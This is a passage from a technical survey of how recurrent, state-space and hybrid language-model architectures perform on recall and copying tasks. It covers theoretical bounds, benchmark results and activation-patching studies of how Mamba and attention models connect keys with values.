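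Chained lookups are harder for hybrids. To find the birthplace of someone's father, a model has to retrieve the father first and then use the result as the key for a second lookup. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) studies a block with one attention layer and recurrent layers before and after it. For two chained lookups in tables with $n$ entries each, the block's size must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, where size is width times precision times one more than the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer.

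This bound is loose at practical sizes. A width of 4,096 and 16-bit precision give a product of 65,536, which, ignoring constants, would be enough for tables with four billion entries. But the existing hybrid designs that Eitan and colleagues trained performed poorly on anything beyond a single lookup, so here too models failed far below the proven limit.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to $L$ lookups in a specially designed task. A small transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can perform them. A hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers can't, even with $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers after each, if heads times dimension times precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the text length. For two lookups, this covers hybrids with one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent ones, but the threshold is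 then $n^{1/1024}$. For a text of a million tokens that is about 1.01, which any real model exceeds. The theorem proves that recurrent layers can't replace the missing attention layers as texts grow without limit, but it doesn't constrain hybrids of the sizes and text lengths in use.

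## Recall and copying benchmarks: which architectures succeed

Trained recurrent models copy far less than their states could hold, so the proven limits are of little use for predicting where real models fail. Researchers locate those failures with small tests, most of which use random symbols so that a model cannot predict the answer from patterns in ordinary language. In the examples below, a slash separates the text from the query.

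| Task | Example input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | c f # d a b f c / # | d |
| Associative recall | a 4 b 3 c 6 / b | 3 |
| MQAR | a 4 b 3 c 6 / c, a | 6, 4 |
| String copying | q d m a k / copy | q d m a k |
| N-gram retrieval | q d m a k t b / d m | a k t |
| Position retrieval | q d m a k / m | position 3 |
| Phone-book lookup | Ann Lee: 555-0142, Raj Sen: 555-0187 / Ann Lee | 555-0142 |

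The tasks differ in how much a model has to remember. In the induction task shown here, the marker # always precedes the symbol to be recalled, so a model can store that one symbol and ignore the rest. In associative recall, the query comes last and could be any key, so the model has to store every pair. String copying requires the model to remember every symbol in order. In position retrieval, the model has to find a symbol and then convert its location into a separate position token.

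### One query and few symbols

The two one-query tasks at the top of the table became standard tests with H3, a state-space model that Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used both to find what earlier state-space models lacked and designed H3 to pass the tasks.

Gu and Dao then made the induction task much longer. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with an alphabet of 16 symbols and tested them on other lengths. The table gives accuracy in percent; random guessing would score about 6%.

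| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 5.5 |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 7.0 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mamba, with only 74,000 parameters, still scored 100% at 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. In a related task called selective copying, a model must reproduce 16 data tokens scattered among noise in a 4,096-token sequence. Mamba scored 99.8%, but only 56.4% when Gu and Dao replaced its state-space layer with S4, which cannot selectively keep noise out of its state.

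The million-token result shows that Mamba can hold a small amount of information for a very long time, but it doesn't test how much Mamba can hold, so a model can be perfect on this task and still do poorly on MQAR. Remembering one of 16 symbols takes four bits. Even if any symbol could be the query, storing the latest successor of each would take only 64 bits. MQAR in its hardest common setting has 64 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The values alone take 832 bits, and the state must also record which key each belongs to. Interference also makes MQAR harder, because keys for 16 symbols can all be orthogonal, but keys for thousands of tokens cannot unless the layer is very wide.

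### Recall in real text

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) showed that this gap matters for language modeling. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some with attention and most with gated convolutions. A gated convolution mixes positions with a learned filter that spans the whole text, then multiplies the result by a function of the current token. H3, Hyena and the early version of RWKV are examples.

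The recall test covers tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as "Potter" the second time "Harry Potter" appears. It excludes pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can memorize a pair like "of the". The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the test text. The table shows the perplexity of models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
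|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than attention did, but not the recall tokens. On average across models, the gated convolutions would close 82% of their gap to attention if they predicted the recall tokens as well as attention does. Even a Hyena model twenty times as large as a 70-million-parameter attention model had a higher perplexity on these tokens (3.43 versus 2.41).

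The 82% figure applies to the convolutional models of 2023, and the comparison did not include Mamba or DeltaNet. The figure also depends on a rule about where recall would help, and a model could predict some of these tokens in other ways. A further experiment by Arora and colleagues strengthens the interpretation. They added three attention layers to a simple gated-convolution model and let them act only on tokens that had already occurred in the text. At about 360 million parameters, perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35. When the attention layers acted on random tokens instead, it was 6.17.

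H3 and Hyena had passed the one-query tasks, so Arora and colleagues designed MQAR as a test that these models would fail for the same reasons they fail on real text. It has many queries, at varying distances from their keys, and a vocabulary larger than the model's width. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the sequence. A fixed filter can carry information forward by a set number of positions, but in MQAR the distance between a query and its key varies. The same type of model needed much less width when its filters depended on the input.

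### State size

Mamba and linear attention do have input-dependent mixing, so the next possible explanation for their weaker recall is the size of their state. Several of the *Zoology* researchers tested this in 2024 with Based, a model that combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens. Widening the window or giving the linear attention larger keys enlarges the state, which improves recall but uses more memory and slows text generation.

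*Rodimus* (2024) also found that recurrent models recalled reliably on MQAR only with a sufficiently large state. But the architecture it introduces recalled more than Mamba models with the same expansion factor, the setting that determines state size, so the way a layer writes to its state matters too.

### Copying strings and looking up numbers

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task. An LSTM with 40 million parameters never learned it.

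The transformers also did better on strings longer than the training length of 50 letters. Their accuracy fell only gradually past that length, while Mamba failed almost immediately. The best transformer, which had the same mix of short-window and whole-text heads as the two-layer copying construction, copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

Jelassi and colleagues then tested pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models with about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both types had the same training data and tokenizer, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text. The prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the passage a third time. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. When the words of each passage were shuffled, both types' performance declined, but Mamba's declined more, and the largest Mamba failed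 on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens.

This result may not reflect a memory limit, even though shuffled text is harder to compress. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the state of the large Mamba models has room for many more than 300 tokens. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data.

Phone-book lookup is much less demanding, since the model has to return only one number. The smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba when the book had at least 70 entries. On questions about a paragraph of ordinary prose, the 2.8-billion-parameter models scored about the same when the paragraph was short, but Mamba's score fell faster as paragraphs grew longer.

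### Hybrids on two kinds of retrieval

A few attention layers can remove much of this weakness. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids of 150 to 170 million parameters on n-gram retrieval. The model receives up to 100 tokens, then a pair of tokens from that sequence, and must output the three tokens that followed the pair.

Hybrids learned the task with the fewest examples, about a tenth of what the pure recurrent models needed. Transformers with RoPE fell in between. Even one attention block after every four Mamba blocks made a large difference, and hybrids with more frequent attention learned faster than the transformers. The hybrids had a state size of 16 per channel, while the recurrent models had up to 64, so a larger state did not make up for the lack of attention.

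Hybrids also handled longer texts best, remaining almost perfect well beyond their training length and losing accuracy only at around 1,000 tokens. Adding more attention blocks made them learn faster but generalize somewhat less well, which suggests that the best proportion of attention depends on what one measures.

The ranking changed on position retrieval, where the model had to give the position of one token in a random ordering of 200 different tokens. Transformers with RoPE reached 95% accuracy after roughly 7 million examples, and hybrids after about 12 million. Mamba and Mamba-2 did not reach 95% within 20 million examples, whatever their state size.

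Too little memory can't explain the failure on position retrieval, because an ordering of 200 tokens takes about 1,245 bits and the state of even the smallest Mamba in the comparison contains 786,432 numbers. But the task also requires the model to learn a separate name for each of 200 positions, so a model can fail even if it finds the token. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that models with Mamba blocks gave neighboring positions similar internal vectors. They suggest that this may slow learning, since the task requires telling neighbors apart.

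### Capacity or training

These results have prompted a dispute over whether recurrent models fail because their states are too small or because the models don't learn to use those states well. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation by changing only the initial weights.

They had noticed that Mamba layers in models that failed to copy drew mostly on recent tokens. Their method, mimetic initialization, sets the decay factors close to 1, so that the state hardly fades. It also gives the matrices $W_C$ and $W_B$, which produce the queries and keys, correlated starting values. The weight that the layer places on an earlier position $i$ then becomes approximately

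$$C_t^\top \bar{A}_t\cdots\bar{A}_{i+1}\bar{B}_i \;\approx\; x_t^\top W_C^\top W_B\, x_i \;\approx\; x_t^\top x_i .$$

The layer therefore starts out close to linear attention and gives the most weight to positions whose vectors resemble the current position's. In Mamba-2, initializing the short convolution to pass on only the current token also helps.

A four-layer Mamba with these starting weights learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings, including many twice as long as those in training. A Mamba-2 with these starting weights and a state size of 32 copied beyond the training length as well as one with ordinary starting weights and a state size of 512. A two-layer Mamba-2 with these starting weights could be trained to copy strings of around 4,000 tokens, while the ordinary version struggled at 1,000. On MQAR, the length limit rose from about 900 tokens to at least 1,800.

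So the ordinary models had failed at lengths that their architecture could handle. Under ordinary initialization, a larger state hardly increased the length a model could copy, but with mimetic initialization, that length grew roughly in proportion to the state. Capacity seems to become the main constraint only once training makes use of it, and even then the models stay far from the theoretical ceiling. If the two-layer model doubles its width of 1,024, as Mamba does, its state contains 524,288 numbers, and a string of 4,000 tokens at 13 bits each would use about a tenth of a bit per number.

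Trockman and colleagues also found that a pretrained Mamba learns to copy much more easily than one with random weights. When they filled a new model with copies of a single layer from a pretrained one, some layers helped far more than others. The most useful layers had slowly fading states and correlated queries and keys, much like the layers that mimetic initialization produces. This is some evidence that the benefit of mimetic initialization extends beyond toy tasks. However, the models still could not copy strings much longer than those they trained on.

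Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reached a similar view by tuning the learning rate. In more than 3,000 training runs, two-layer attention models solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow range. The *Zoology* experiments had tried only four rates, which can miss that range. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do.

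Shape mattered as well. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained these models on string copying:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with RoPE | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Researchers often give Mamba twice as many layers as a transformer to match their parameter counts. Here that choice would have made Mamba look almost incapable of copying. If both of the larger Mamba models store the same number of values per channel, the wide one has about 31% less state in total than the deep one, but more in each layer. State per layer may matter more than total state if one layer has to do most of the copying.

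Attention showed the opposite pattern on MQAR. A single attention layer failed at every width up to 2,048, as expected from the lower bound for one-layer transformers, while two layers were enough even at a width of 64. Mamba solved the task with one layer.

DeltaNet was much less sensitive to the learning rate than Mamba or Mamba-2. In one-layer models up to width 256, it was about as stable as a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay, which DeltaNet lacks, makes the other two harder to train because it weakens the training signal about early tokens. This would also explain why mimetic initialization helps, since it nearly removes decay at the start of training, but neither team tested the explanation directly.

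Okpekpe and Orvieto's results show that a low score at one width and a few learning rates is poor evidence of a memory limit. They also argue that the main difference between transformers and state-space models is how easily they train. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the counting theorem applies however well a model is trained, and some recurrent models in their own experiments, such as Hyena, remained well behind attention at small widths after tuning.

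### Gradual and abrupt learning

In transformers, induction heads form suddenly, and the loss drops at the same time. Recurrent models might show a similar drop if they learned recall with the same kind of circuit. Okpekpe and Orvieto looked for one in one-layer models trained on MQAR. Hyena improved smoothly, with accuracy rising as the loss fell. The attention model's loss changed suddenly, but its accuracy barely moved.

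They suggest that training was pushing the attention layer toward an induction head, which could not work without a second layer. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to guess among the values in the text without learning which value belongs to which key. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192, this would cut the loss from about 9 to 2.8 but raise accuracy to only 6%. The one-layer transformers averaged about one correct pair per sequence, whatever the number of pairs, which is what such guessing would produce.

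The evidence on Mamba is unclear because the paper describes the same curve in two ways. The text reports a pronounced bump in Mamba's loss, as with attention, but the figure caption calls Mamba's learning smooth. The abstract says that one-layer recurrent models do not learn in a way that resembles the formation of induction heads.

*Retrievit* gives clearer evidence, though on a different task, position retrieval. The transformers' loss stayed flat for about 7 million examples and then fell steeply, and accuracy rose at all positions together. Mamba models began to improve after about 2 million examples. They first learned to locate tokens near the beginning and end of the text, then slowly learned to locate those in the middle. Hybrids also began to improve early, and later improved steeply.

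These curves show that recurrent models can learn retrieval piece by piece. They don't rule out a two-step mechanism, which could also develop gradually, and an abrupt rise would not prove that a model has one.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Newer recurrent layers combine decay with some form of the delta rule. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on MQAR, including Gated DeltaNet, its successor Gated DeltaNet-2, RWKV-7 and MesaNet, along with a new design called the Bayesian Layer.

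Besides the memory matrix, the Bayesian Layer keeps a second matrix $P_t$ that tracks how uncertain the stored content is in each direction of key space. DeltaNet writes each correction along the key $k_t$, while the Bayesian Layer writes it along $\bar{P}_t k_t$, where $\bar{P}_t$ is the uncertainty just before the write. The Bayesian Layer therefore changes the memory least in directions where earlier tokens have left little uncertainty.

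If two keys of length one overlap by 0.77, a delta-rule write to the first changes the answer for the second by 0.77 times as much as it changes the answer for the first. In a worked example from Dowling and colleagues, the Bayesian Layer reduces this ratio to about 0.25 after several writes to the second key. Resetting the uncertainty to the same value in all directions at every step turns the layer into a delta-rule layer. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (which gives each key dimension its own decay) are special cases of this kind.

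In a test where keys overlapped by 0.98, the models stored target pairs and then wrote 64 times to each of the nearly identical keys. The Bayesian Layer recalled 65% of the targets, while the delta rule and linear attention recalled almost none. Few keys in a trained model are likely to be this similar, so the test isolates interference but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Dowling and colleagues trained two-layer models on MQAR sequences of up to 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of 1,024. At a width of 256, the Bayesian Layer, MesaNet and RWKV-7 had similarly high recall. At a width of 128, the Bayesian Layer had higher recall than the other two. Good recall at four times the training length is a clear advance on the gated convolutions of 2023, which needed a width equal to the sequence length even when the training and test lengths were the same. The comparison does not include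 Kimi Delta Attention or Mamba-3.

Attention was still the most accurate on real text. Dowling and colleagues trained models with 14 to 17 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and, as in *Zoology*, measured accuracy on rare pairs that had occurred earlier in the text. Putting the Bayesian update into Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, with the rest of each model unchanged, improved their recall and left overall perplexity about the same.

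Replacing four of the 24 recurrent layers in a pretrained 340-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet with layers that use a better update rule improved recall. On tests that hide facts in 8,000 tokens of text, the modified model scored 25.5%, compared with 20.5% for a version trained further without the new layers. Retrieval from long texts remains difficult for a recurrent model of this size.

### What accuracy leaves open

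Two models can get the same score in different ways. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer experiments, attention scored 2% on MQAR. With a short convolution on its queries, keys and values, it scored 99%, the same as Mamba. A convolution on only the keys or only the values was enough, because either one adds information about a key to the position of the value that follows it. A convolution on only the queries cannot do this, and it did not help. Mamba still scored 98% when trained without a convolution, so it does not rely on one the way attention does.

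Okpekpe and Orvieto take this as evidence that Mamba's ability comes from the state-space layer itself, but they do not show how the layer connects a value with the key before it. The experiment also compares models trained separately. A model trained without a convolution may learn another method, so we cannot infer from its success what the convolution does in a model that has one.

Tests with several possible answers can help show how a model retrieves one. Pantazopoulos and colleagues put the queried pair into the text more than once, each time with a different continuation. Transformers chose each continuation about equally often. When the query came before the text, Mamba-2 chose the continuation in the last segment more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with later matches replacing or outweighing earlier ones in Mamba-2's state, which could be caused by either the state's decay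 or the way the layer writes new matches.

After mimetic initialization, a Mamba layer that had learned to copy had an implicit attention map much like that of a softmax-attention layer in the same place. The resemblance was weaker on associative recall. Even a close match would not show where the model joins a key to its value. Determining that requires interventions on the model's activations.

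## Interventions on small models trained to recall

Suppose a model reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 / C" and answers 3. If it uses an induction circuit, an earlier layer has stored C at the position of 3; if it uses direct retrieval, none has. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tell the two apart by transplanting activations in small trained models. (The lead author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora who led *Zoology*.)

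### Corrupting and restoring a key

Most of the models have two layers. Arora and colleagues run a model on the original text and save its internal vectors. They then replace the first C with another key, such as G, giving "A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 / C". The query now has no match, and the probability of 3 drops sharply. Finally, they run the corrupted text again, but replace the vector entering the second layer at a chosen position with the one saved from the original run. If the probability of 3 recovers, that vector carried the missing information.

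| Restored position | What a recovery there means |
|---|---|
| The earlier C (key) | The first layer left C in place, and the second layer does the retrieval |
| 3 (value) | The first layer copied C to the position of 3, as in an induction circuit |
| The final C (query) | The first layer had already retrieved the answer |

The tokens at the value and query positions are the same in both texts. If restoring one of those vectors brings the answer back, it must contain something that the first layer moved there from the earlier C. The size of the recovery is

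$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. If corruption lowers it from 0.90 to 0 and the transplant raises it to 0.81, the score is 0.9. Arora and colleagues left out models in which corruption made a difference of 0.01 or less, since those had almost nothing to restore.

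Each text contained 32 key-value pairs, with keys and values drawn from separate sets in a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The training set had 100,032 texts, each with a single query after a divider, and the loss counted only the answer to that query. The models had widths from 16 to 256 and were trained with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03.

### Recovery at the value

The attention models answered every test query correctly at widths of 32 and above. In nearly all of these models, restoring the value position recovered the whole loss, as expected from an induction circuit.

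Based also recovered when the intervention was at the value, with an accuracy of up to 99.1%. The version in this experiment has a gated convolution over three tokens as its first layer and linear attention as its second, with no softmax attention. At the position of 3, the convolution covers 2, C and 3, so it can add information about C to the vector for 3. The linear attention layer can then store 3 under C and return it when C appears again. Based thus performs both steps of an induction circuit, in separate layers, with a fixed-size memory.

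### Recovery at the query

Mamba reached 91.3% at width 256, the best of the remaining models in the first round of experiments. Arora and colleagues recovered its answer by restoring the query position, while restoring the value position had little effect, so the first layer had already retrieved the answer. DeltaNet, which they added later, also recovered when they restored the query position.

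BaseConv, a simple gated-convolution model, and H3 failed at the task, and Hyena reached only 29.7% at width 256. In the better Hyena and H3 models, recovery occurred at the query, as in Mamba, so the place of recovery alone does not predict how well a model recalls.

If one layer performs all of the recall, a model should not need a second, so Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models to check. Mamba's accuracy at width 256 rose to 96.3%, and Hyena's barely changed. Attention failed, as the lower bound for one-layer transformers would suggest. Based also failed, but this is not evidence about linear attention, because the one-layer version contains only the three-token convolution, which cannot reach from the query to most of the pairs.

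In three-layer models, Mamba usually still retrieved the answer in the first layer. Some Mamba models used the last layer, and none used the middle one. Attention and Based mostly retrieved the answer in the second layer, one layer after the key could have reached the value.

Arora and colleagues describe direct retrieval as the less efficient method and cite Jelassi and colleagues as evidence that it has worse capacity. The citation does not quite support this, because Jelassi and colleagues' counting argument limits every model with a fixed-size state, including Based. The bound is the same whichever position or layer connects the key with the value.

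### Inside Mamba's first layer

Mamba's first layer has two parts that move information, the short convolution and the state-space recurrence, so a transplant between the two layers can't show how the first layer finds the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore trained Mamba models with convolutions of different lengths. Mamba failed at associative recall unless it had a convolution that covered at least two tokens. The Based model also relied on its convolution.

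They also traced where the convolution sends the key. In most of the Mamba models that learned the task, it sent the key to the next key, not to the value as one would expect from the "Harry Potter" example. In the example text, this would work as follows.

1. At F, a convolution over four tokens mixes 2, C, 3 and F. The resulting vector contains both C and 3.
2. The recurrence computes its write from this mixed vector. It can store information about 3 under a key derived from C, although neither token is the current one.
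3. At the final C, the layer computes a query from C, reads the state and gets 3.

A convolution over two tokens could not work this way, because at F it would cover only 3 and F. It can carry C only as far as the position of 3.

### The same circuit in the weights

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) looked for the connection in the trained weights. They removed the gate, the decay and the nonlinearities from a one-layer Mamba, leaving a two-token convolution followed by linear attention.

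Single weight matrices in such a model are hard to read. One can rotate the embedding and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output, so many different sets of weights compute the same thing. Koren and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices along each path through the model, from vocabulary to vocabulary. One product gives the match between a stored position and the query position, each described by its current token and the one before. It has four blocks:

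| | Query position: previous token | Query position: current token |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored position: previous token** | near zero | large |
| **Stored position: current token** | near zero | near zero |

The layer compares the current query only with the token before each stored position. A second product determines what the layer outputs from a matching position, which is only the token at that position. When 3 follows C, the layer therefore stores 3 under C. Training produced the same arrangement that Huang and colleagues had built by hand for Mamba-2.

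The state looks random. When Koren and colleagues projected it back onto the vocabulary, they got a table with one row and one column per token, and the large entries marked the pairs in the text.

The simplified model recalled almost perfectly with the convolution and failed completely without it. It failed because a linear-attention layer without decay adds one term per token to its state, and if each term depends only on its own token, the order of the tokens makes no difference. For example, "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" leave the same state. This argument does not apply to full Mamba, because its decay makes the state depend on order.

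Koren and colleagues also predict how often a single query will succeed in a layer with embedding width $D$, $N$ state numbers per channel, $N_f$ pairs and $V$ tokens:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The first term is the strength of the correct answer relative to the interference from other pairs, and the second reflects the chance that one of many wrong tokens scores higher. For 32 pairs, 8,192 tokens and Mamba's usual 16 state numbers per channel, the formula gives an accuracy of about 16% at width 32, 65% at width 64 and 99% at width 128. The two-layer Mamba of Arora and colleagues reached only 91.3% at width 256, so its state probably did not limit its accuracy.

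According to the formula, reliable recall requires a state that grows in proportion to $N_f \log V$. Koren and colleagues prove that any recurrent model with fixed numerical precision needs its state to grow at least that fast. Mamba can therefore perform recall in one layer with a state as small as the counting argument allows, up to a constant factor. The formula holds for the simplified model. Full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers adjusted one constant, which suggests a similar mechanism but is weaker evidence than evidence from the weights themselves.

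### Does it count as induction?

In an early version of their paper, Arora and colleagues wrote that most state-space models, including Mamba, do not learn induction and instead compute the key-value association only at the end. In the final version, they write that Mamba does perform induction, because the convolution first brings the key and value together and the recurrence then retrieves the value. They grant that the next key is an unusual place to bring the two together.

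Okpekpe and Orvieto use a stricter definition, which follows the original circuit and requires two attention heads in different layers, one for each step.

| Requirement | Two-layer attention | Two-layer Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value connected before the query | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connected at the value's position | Yes | Yes | Usually at the next key |
| Connection and retrieval in different layers | Yes | Yes | No |
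| Attention heads perform both steps | Yes | No | No |

Any recurrent model that succeeds at the task meets the first requirement almost automatically. It answers from its state alone, so the state must already record which value belongs to which key. In this sense, the model makes the association in advance, and the early version's description of Mamba cannot be literally right. A transformer can succeed without meeting the requirement, because attention can access every earlier position.

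The differences in the other rows are real, and they affect what a researcher would find by looking for induction heads in the usual way. Olsson and colleagues' behavioral test measures attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. If Mamba stores the pair at the next key, the strongest weight in its implicit attention map should fall on F instead of 3, so a head could retrieve the right token and still fail the test.

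Mamba performs the same function as an induction circuit, but with different components in a different arrangement. It still fits the definition of direct retrieval because no earlier layer prepares the value's position. Calling the mechanism induction is reasonable if the word refers to what the circuit achieves, but the name does not indicate that a fixed mixture of neighboring tokens has replaced the previous-token head.

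### Is the convolution necessary?

In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, one-layer Mamba models without a convolution scored 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the failures that Arora and colleagues found. Okpekpe and Orvieto used widths of up to 2,048 and trained models to recall many values per text, while Arora and colleagues used widths of up to 256 and one value per text. The learning rates may matter even more. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models per experiment, which is about seven learning rates for each combination of architecture and width if the models were spread evenly over the six architectures and five widths. Those seven rates covered a thousandfold range, and the range that works for Mamba can be narrow enough to fall between them.

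In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) compared newer layers with and without a four-token convolution. Their models had one layer, a width of 32 and a state of 1,024 numbers, and had to recall values from 32 pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent over at least ten training runs. Guessing among the values in the text would score about 7%.

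| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| RWKV-7 without its delta-rule term | 39.0 | 95.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 |

The convolution helped every layer and made the others nearly equal. The delta-rule term in RWKV-7 added about three points with the convolution and 26 without it. The Mamba-2 figures come from a simple implementation that trains poorly. The official one, with its convolution, scored 86.7% at the same learning rate and 95.5% after tuning. When Boesch and Wee swapped the values among the keys in the test texts, the models gave the new values, so they had not merely learned to favor certain symbols.

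Tuning the learning rate narrowed the gap for Gated DeltaNet, which reached 87.0% without a convolution and 99.9% with one. Mamba-2 without a convolution never got above 17.2%. Poor tuning therefore exaggerates the need for a convolution, but how much a well-tuned model still needs one depends on the type of layer.

The update rules may explain this. Mamba-2 shrinks everything in a head by the same factor, so without a convolution the earlier C has almost no way to affect what the layer writes at 3. Under the delta rule, each write also depends on what the state already holds, so if the keys for C and 3 overlap, some information about C enters the write at 3. RWKV-7 without its delta-rule term still has a separate decay for each key dimension, and its score lies in between. The original Mamba, which Okpekpe and Orvieto tested, also has a decay that varies across its state, which may partly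 explain why it could do without a convolution. Nobody has confirmed this by tracing the information through such a model.

Training data can matter as much as the layer. In another experiment, Boesch and Wee put only four pairs at the start of a text, filled the middle with distractors and placed one query at the end. Two-layer attention scored 100%, and all the recurrent models scored at chance, even with convolutions. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between pairs and query during training and added more queries, a Gated DeltaNet with a convolution learned the task in five of ten runs. The improvement seems to have come from the varied distance. A version of the model that reads text in both directions learned the task in seven of ten runs with varied distance alone, and in one of ten with more queries alone. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, the queried pair could be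 anywhere in the list, so the distance already varied.

Boesch and Wee compare separately trained models, so their results show what a convolution contributes to learning, not where a trained model connects a key with its value. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) describes transplants within the recurrent layers of small RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet models that recall records from a list, with or without a cue for one of them. One intervention replaces a single write signal at the cued record with the same signal from a run without the cue. Another copies half of the state from a run with the cue into a run without it. Both test how the cue changes what the state keeps rather than how a key-value pair enters it.

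### When key and value are not adjacent

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a convolution with fixed weights is enough to connect them. In language, related words can be separated by others. To identify who ordered the fish in "Anna ordered the soup and Ben, as usual, the fish", a model must connect "Ben" and "fish" across the words between them. Arora and colleagues designed a task with this property, Associative Treecall.

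Its texts come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several others with some probability. Suppose one rule turns S into X b h, and another turns X into c d k. S then produces the text "c d k b h". The last symbol of a rule is the parent of the others, so k is the parent of c and d. Likewise, h is the parent of b and of k, the last symbol of the part that replaced X. The query gives a child, and the model has to return its parent. The parent of d is the next token, but the parent of c is two tokens away. In the main experiment, the grammar had 20 output symbols, and each rule replaced a symbol with up to five symbols.

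Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture at every width. Attention, Based and BaseConv again recovered mainly at the value, which here is the parent. Mamba with its usual convolution recovered at the key or the query, so it again used direct retrieval.

Arora and colleagues then removed the convolution, which had ruined Mamba's accuracy on associative recall. On Treecall, Mamba still scored 93.4% at width 256, a little worse than with the convolution. Based scored 92.2% and BaseConv 89.7%. With 320 test texts, the difference between Mamba and Based is about four answers. Removing the convolution, or limiting it to the current token, also moved Mamba's recovery mainly to the value. Its first layer had stored the child at the parent's position, and its second layer used that to answer the query. This is two-layer induction in a model without attention, and it meets every requirement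 in the table above except the one for attention heads.

Treecall encourages models to learn this method because the distance between a child and its parent varies, which limits how useful a convolution can be. A recurrent layer can hold the children in its state until the parent arrives, however many tokens that takes. The grammar may make this easier because it draws parents from their own distributions, so a model can often recognize a parent from its symbol alone. Arora and colleagues did not trace how the first layer does it.

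The result also changes how to interpret Mamba's failure on associative recall, because moving a key to the next position is easier than moving a child over a varying distance. A recurrent layer that forgets quickly, with a rule such as $h_t = 0.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, adds a faint copy of the previous token to each position, and a second layer could match against that copy. Two Mamba layers without convolutions therefore have the components needed for an induction circuit, but they failed to learn one on associative recall. This fits Okpekpe and Orvieto's view that training is often the obstacle.

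Treecall scores should be interpreted with some caution because every text comes from the same grammar and some parents are more likely than others. Even when the key was corrupted, models gave the correct answer a probability well above zero. One-layer attention, which cannot form an induction circuit, reached 74.7% at width 256, compared with 96.3% for two layers. In another test, Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs from training. Attention scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on withheld ones. Mamba also generalized to new pairs, though less well than attention and with more signs of memorization. Recovery occurred in largely the same place for familiar and withheld pairs, so the models did not switch to another mechanism when they could not rely on memory of the grammar.

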